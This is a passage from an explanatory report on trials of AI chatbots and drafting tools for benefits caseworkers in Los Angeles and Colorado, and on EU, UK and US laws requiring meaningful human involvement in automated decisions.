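Halfway through the test, the researchers checked participants' attention by telling them to select an answer they would not otherwise choose. Of the 125 caseworkers, 46 (37%) failed. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results, arguing that caseworkers are also distracted in their real work. The 79 who passed gained an average of 21 points from the chatbots, the same as the whole group, and their scores levelled off in the same way. Inattention therefore does not explain why scores levelled off, though it may account for some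 of the rejected suggestions.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or other tools, and the simulated suggestions did not cite any sources. More than 60% of these caseworkers normally use Google at least once a day. With a policy manual open, they might have scored better alone and caught more wrong suggestions, though they spent so little time on each question that they might not have looked anything up. The trial measured how well people can judge advice from memory, which is probably closer to working with a client on the phone than to working at a desk with time to check.

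### Nava's chatbot in daily use

Michael Chen, one of the researchers who ran the trial, worked for Nava, a company that had built a real chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles County. According to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost*, the chatbot draws on a fixed set of approved documents, summarises the answer and quotes passages from the source. The language model does not alter the quotations, so a caseworker can compare them with the summary.

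This chatbot answered the trial's questions correctly 85% of the time. When the researchers removed the answer options, so it had to reply in its own words as it would in real use, its accuracy fell to 76%. Both figures are well above the break-even points for the 35 matched questions and for the whole test.

Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access tried the chatbot, and they sent it an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use fell over time. Caseworkers used the chatbot more at sites that dealt with many new clients quickly than at sites that worked with the same people for months. They also used it more where managers kept encouraging it.

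Low use isn't necessarily a failure. According to Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others found it lacked local information, such as nearby shelters, or worried that its rules were out of date. Some preferred official websites, which are a reasonable place to check a rule.

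Another, more worrying reason some caseworkers did not ask the chatbot is that they felt they already knew the answer. In the trial, every question came with a suggestion, so even confident caseworkers saw it, but in the pilot, a caseworker who was sure of a wrong answer had no reason to open the chatbot. The gains in the trial are therefore likely larger than an office would see in practice, even with an equally accurate chatbot.

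The pilot did not measure whether clients got better advice. Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%, but that estimate comes from the trial with simulated suggestions. Accuracy there improved by 21 percentage points from a base of 49%, a relative increase of a little over 40%. The pilot's results on whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome were promising but inconclusive, partly because too few caseworkers answered the final survey.

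Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short summary of the evaluation in an online library, blurs these distinctions. It says the trial and the pilot together demonstrated the 40% improvement. It also says the chatbot reduced the effort of learning the rules, which Chen and colleagues did not establish.

### AI-drafted questions in Colorado

In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues tested their tool, which drafts questions to claimants and employers when an unemployment claim is unclear. Unlike Michigan's MiDAS, the tool makes no findings about anyone.

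A good questionnaire must be grammatical and also ask for the facts needed to decide the claim. Suppose a claimant writes that she resigned because the night shift was short-staffed and unsafe. If the caseworker asks only "Why did you quit?", she will repeat the same answer. Asking what happened, whom she told and what the employer did about it may let the caseworker decide the claim without writing to her again.

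Eight caseworkers reviewed old claims in which the worker had resigned. The researchers drew 200 claims and assigned each to four of the caseworkers, two with the tool and two without. Each caseworker alternated weeks with and without the tool, so that the comparison did not depend on who had it. The caseworkers produced 788 drafts.

Six members of the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated which would be better to send. They made 1,598 comparisons among four kinds of questionnaire: those written by caseworkers with the tool, by caseworkers without it, and by the AI alone, and those the agency had sent when the claim was new.

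| Comparison | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against the one originally sent | 90 | AI preferred in 54%, original in 31% (*p* = 0.1) |
| Unaided caseworker in the trial against the one originally sent | 105 | Trial version preferred in 56%, original in 26% (*p* = 0.001) |
| Caseworker with the tool against caseworker without it | 750 | No clear difference (*p* = 0.37) |
| Caseworker with the tool against AI alone | 202 | Caseworker's version preferred (*p* < 0.001) |

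The tool saved caseworkers an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. Caseworkers said it helped them handle simple claims quickly, but on complicated ones, editing the draft used up the time saved. The average questionnaire grew slightly, from 3.8 to 4.3 questions. An extra question might save a second round of letters or might only give the claimant more to fill in, and the trial did not follow claims far enough to show which.

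### Why past records were a misleading comparison

The AI's drafts were better than past questionnaires, but unaided caseworkers in the trial beat those questionnaires by at least as much, so the AI alone cannot explain the improvement. An agency that had compared the drafts only with its past questionnaires would have missed this and concluded that the tool helped. Even that comparison was weak evidence, because a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

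Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The agency chose the participants, who may have been better than its average caseworker. They also worked without a backlog, on a screen that brought the relevant details together. And people often take more care when they know researchers are studying them. The trial can't separate these causes, but if staff write better questions when they have enough time and a clearer screen, an agency could try giving them those first, which could be a cheaper remedy than AI.

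Reviewers preferred questionnaires written by the AI alone to those written by real caseworkers under real pressure. So such a tool might help far more in a recession, when an agency hires hundreds of inexperienced people, than it did in a calm test with good staff. Magesh and colleagues think this is likely, but it remains a prediction. An agency could test it by giving the tool to a random half of new recruits during a busy period.

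Two participants said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated these participants' unaided drafts below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when the two used the tool. An agency that wants more consistent decisions would welcome that, but a result from two people needs repeating.

The language model was also small by current standards. Colorado required claimants' data to stay inside its own secure system, so the researchers adapted an open model, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, that they could run there. A stronger model might need less editing, but whether that saved staff time would depend on how much they trusted it. The Los Angeles caseworkers made little use of improvements in the AI advice beyond a certain point.

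### Did the Colorado caseworkers rely on the drafts too much?

The Colorado caseworkers sent the AI's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely only 1% of the time. They usually edited it, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. Magesh and colleagues report little evidence of either automation bias or its opposite.

This is encouraging, but the Colorado trial was a weaker test than the one in Los Angeles because nobody planted errors in the drafts. In Los Angeles, the researchers planted wrong suggestions and counted how many people accepted them. A caseworker can rewrite every sentence of a questionnaire without noticing that it never asks about the employer's final warning. To measure how often caseworkers miss such omissions, researchers would have to remove an important topic from some drafts and see how often caseworkers put it back.

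Differences between the two tasks could also mean that the Colorado result is genuine. A caseworker can check a draft question against the claim on the same screen, but the food stamp rules are not on the screen, so a caseworker who does not know a rule has little basis for judging the chatbot's answer. Tools that work from material the caseworker can see may be easier to supervise than tools that supply missing knowledge, though no trial has compared the two directly.

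### What staff satisfaction can measure

All eight Colorado caseworkers rated the tool as useful, and six said they would use it regularly, so a survey alone would have supported buying it. Half of the caseworkers believed it saved time, although the measured saving was close to zero.

In Los Angeles, about three-quarters of the caseworkers who saw suggestions called them very or extremely helpful. But people could not tell whether their chatbot was right 60% or 98% of the time, so high ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

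How good satisfaction scores look also depends on how an organisation presents them. Chen and colleagues reported a Net Promoter Score of 11 for the Nava chatbot. This is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unlikely to. Since 40% were in the first group, about 29% must have been in the second. A later article, Nava's *New year, new challenges* (2026), reported that caseworkers gave the chatbot 8 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. Both figures could come from the same answers, but 8 out of 10 sounds much better.

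Surveys are still useful because staff probably won't open a tool they dislike, and developers can fix problems that staff report, such as missing local information. Specific questions may also reveal more than general ones. In Colorado, all the caseworkers said the tool was useful, but only the two whose work improved said it had suggested topics they would have missed.

### Food assistance tools in 2026

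States have a growing financial reason to try such tools, because those that pay the wrong amount of food stamps more often will have to cover a larger share of the programme's cost. Organisations' publications about newer tools mostly describe plans and early pilots. Chen and colleagues listed five Nava tools as of December 2025. The chatbot had completed its pilot, and three others were being piloted: one to suggest local services, one to fill in application forms and one to check documents. A tool to summarise calls was only a proof of concept.

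The form-filling assistant is furthest along. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reported in March that about a dozen staff at a Riverside County agency were using it. It completes a client's benefit application using information from several sources, and is meant to make forms quicker to fill in and more accurate. Nava's 2026 article says that such tools improve services when teams keep human expertise at the centre, but gives no error rates or time savings for this assistant.

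Those figures would matter because checking a completed form is hard. If an application had 60 fields and the assistant got each one wrong 1% of the time, 45% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), assuming the errors were independent. A caseworker would have to find an outdated entry, such as a former employer's name or last year's rent, among dozens of correct ones. The useful test would be to plant a few such errors and count how many of them caseworkers noticed.

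Maryland is at an earlier stage. Nava is building open-source AI tools with the state to help it apply new federal rules on food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nava's *Caseworker Empowerment Toolkit* page links to a Baltimore Sun headline about more than $2.6 million in grants for AI work there, but the grants are not evidence that the tools work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a simulation, so it cannot show how staff would respond to the advice.

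The evidence on the accuracy of current models is firmer, though it does not cover staff who use them. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on realistic food stamp questions from across the United States. A second model plays the client and answers follow-up questions. A third marks the conversation against a list of about seven points per question that experts consider necessary. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, covered 77% of these points. The marking model's judgments matched those of experts on about 81% of the points in a sample, and its mistakes were more often too harsh than too lenient.

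This 77% counts points within an answer, while the 76% that Nava's chatbot scored on open questions counts whole answers, so the two are not comparable. An answer can cover most of the points and still omit the deadline that the client needed. The break-even formula uses the share of whole answers that are right, so the 77% can't be put into it directly.

The test suggests that caseworkers should be most careful with AI advice on the procedures of particular states and local offices, recent changes in the law, and cases where several rules interact. Vals AI found that models performed poorly in these areas. Among twelve models, the ability to hold a conversation, including asking follow-up questions, raised the average score by about 24 points, while web search alone added fewer than five.

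Speed is another limitation for staff. Claude Opus 5 averaged 30 minutes per conversation, not counting the simulated client's turns, which is too slow for a caseworker with someone on the phone. Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and covered 65% of the points.

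## Laws that require a human in the decision

Several laws require a person to take part in important decisions that an algorithm helps to make. These laws mostly concern who that person is and what powers they have, whereas the trials in Los Angeles and Colorado measured how well caseworkers used the AI's output. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that as early as 1978, a French law barred courts from relying on automated processing alone for decisions that assessed a person's behaviour, and that a European directive extended the principle in 1995.

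An invented case makes it easier to compare the current rules. A tool flags benefit claims that look like overpayments and proposes to stop each payment. An officer approves 60 of these proposals a day. She has the authority to reject any of them and rejects about one a week. She works seven and a half hours a day, so she has at most seven and a half minutes per file. A proper check, including a call to the employer for pay records, would take 20 minutes, so checking all 60 files would take 20 hours.

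### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 covers the officer's case depends on whether the decision was based solely on automated processing. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

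Austria's highest administrative court applied the SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), to job-seekers' scores. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a person called OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed because the lender "draws strongly" on the score and refuses loans "in almost all cases" where it is low, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court also saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody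 invokes it, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

The officer approves about 300 proposals for each one she rejects, so a court could find that the flag decides the outcome in almost all cases. But a careful officer with a very accurate tool might have the same record. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), the SCHUFA ruling rested on a factual finding about how the bank used the score. A claimant would need similar evidence about how the officer uses the flag. Austria's courts and regulator spent five years arguing over the same question about one employment service.

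Even if the claimant won, the agency might be able to keep using the tool. Article 22 permits a solely automated decision if a national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, if a contract makes it necessary, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency would most likely rely on a national law. If the tool used health data, the agency would also need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

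### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) examines this requirement for courts.

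The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The tool in the invented case would therefore be high-risk. It is less clear whether a hotline risk score would be, because the list does not name child protection.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

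Once the duties apply, the agency will have to give the officer training, authority and the necessary "support". Neither article explicitly mentions time. A claimant's lawyer could argue that an officer with little more than a third of the time she needs lacks that support, but the Act sets no minimum. The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the system records how long files are open, the logs might show that she had one open for only 40 seconds. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watchlist, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify each match separately, but this requirement does not cover benefits decisions.

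### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since rewritten its rules on solely automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

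The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. The restrictions don't apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The officer with 60 files would pass that test just by having authority over the decisions.

She would have to do more to pass the ordinary test. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under the guidance, the reviewer should have discretion to change the decision, be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. She should meet these criteria for every decision before it takes effect, because spot checks would leave some people's cases unchecked. The organisation should also record how she was involved.

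The draft sets no minimum review time. But if pay records are relevant and the officer cannot obtain them in seven and a half minutes, she cannot take them into account, and her approval of those files is probably not meaningful. A court or regulator would have to draw that conclusion, since the draft does not state it.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the view of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system. The ICO also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

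The rules may still change. The ICO's consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work on 30 September. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement. They could require enough time for each file, or declare that a quick approval is sufficient.

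### US federal guidance

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements.

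The memorandum is addressed to federal agencies. It applies to the officer's tool if she works for the Social Security Administration, but not if she works for a state unemployment agency or a county welfare office, even if federal money pays for the benefits. All the American tools described in earlier sections belonged to states, counties or their contractors. Claimants in state and county programs depend on constitutional rights and on state laws such as Michigan's ban on fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified.

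| Rule | Time per file | Competence | Authority to reject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No minimum | In guidelines only | In guidelines only | Guidelines advise recording the person's role |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No minimum, though "support" might include it | Required, with training | Required | Logs for at least six months |
| UK Act and draft guidance | No minimum | In draft guidance | In draft guidance | Draft guidance asks for a record of the person's involvement |
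| US memorandum, federal agencies only | No minimum | Training required | "Suitable" oversight required | Testing before use, then monitoring |

Lawmakers can reasonably decline to set a fixed review time, because one file may need two minutes and another fifty. But they could require an agency to estimate how long a proper check takes and to employ enough staff for it. In the invented case, the agency would need nearly three officers instead of one. None of the four rules expressly requires the agency to measure how many wrong flags the officer catches.

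### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that most of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when they often cannot. Research on automation bias and on decisions made with algorithms gives little reason to expect people to reliably spot a tool's errors, or to improve the result when they override it.

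Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed tool easier to adopt. An agency that would hesitate to let software stop people's benefits may go ahead if an officer approves each case. If the decisions are wrong, the agency can point to the officer's approval. Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies avoid accountability.

He proposes that before agencies use a tool, they show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. In the invented case, the agency might plant 50 wrong flags in old files and give officers seven and a half minutes to review each file. If the officers caught only five of the wrong flags, the agency would have to find more staff, restrict the tool or abandon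 it. Amsterdam did something similar when it set criteria for its welfare model and cancelled the model after a failed pilot, although the city's elected council had little say beforehand.

In trials in Colorado and Northampton County, children fared better on some measures when caseworkers had a score they were free to disregard. These results count against a sweeping version of Green's first argument, but they do not show that a right to reject the score is enough on its own. The Colorado teams discussed each case together and knew about the new allegation, which was not part of the tool's data. An agency could use such a trial as the evidence that Green's proposal calls for, as long as its own staff worked under similar conditions.

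### What a claimant can enforce

A better reply to Green is that people can enforce a legal duty after a tool is in use, whereas public approval before launch would not by itself help someone whose payments stop two years later. Austria's regulator could challenge the employment service's algorithm in court only because Article 22 existed, and the case led a court to examine what advisers would actually do.

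The duty to explain automated decisions has also become stronger. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court. Three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, according to Rijo.

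However, these rights mostly apply only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes human review as both a factor in whether a decision legally counts as solely automated and a compliance task in its own right. In guidance on recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* tells employers they may either involve a person meaningfully, which takes the decision outside these provisions, or automate the decision with the required safeguards.

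An agency therefore has an incentive to add a person and describe the involvement as meaningful. If a court accepts that description for the officer with 60 files, the claimant loses the special right to contest an automated decision, although she can still use ordinary benefit appeals. If the court rejects it, she has that right, but she first has to find out how the officer works. The AI Act partly addresses this problem, because Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision even if a human made the decision.

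### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, although a light on their control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

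The officer is in a similar position. If the tool misreads payslips from one employer and she approves 200 wrong proposals, her name is on all 200. The manager who set her workload and the developer who wrote the software do not appear in the files. Social workers who use AI note-taking tools have also told researchers that they take full responsibility for the text.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) suggests matching a person's responsibility to what they can do. It uses ideas from the theory of computation to distinguish three arrangements. In the first, a person watches but does not affect the result. In the second, the person takes one action after the machine has done its work. In the third, the person and the machine exchange information repeatedly before reaching a result. The officer's approval is the second type. If she could correct a wrong wage figure, rerun the tool and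 ask what had changed, she would be closer to the third, and holding her responsible would be fairer. The paper argues that UK and EU law should recognise these differences and avoid scapegoating people who have little influence.

Agencies can be in the officer's position too, because developers can pass liability on to them. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded on 14 September that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass on liability. The organisations that use their systems often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent the harm.

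By contrast, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, considers existing English law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. It expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability: no regulation, no caselaw, no problem for English law*. That works best when both sides can bargain. A small council may have to accept a standard contract in which it promises to check every output. If 200 people then lose their benefits because of the payslip fault, the council may have to compensate them and be unable to recover the money from the developer.

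The committee called for an AI Bill that would require due diligence from everyone who designs, develops or uses a high-risk system, in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and high-risk systems would need approval before use. The committee also called for stronger data protection rules on automated decisions. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. The government had two months to respond.

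Dividing the duties by role would suit the invented case. Only the developer can examine how the software reads payslips before any council buys it, so the developer should have to test for that fault. But the council decides how many files the officer receives each morning, and it should still be held responsible for giving her 20 hours of work to do in a day, even if more liability moves to developers.
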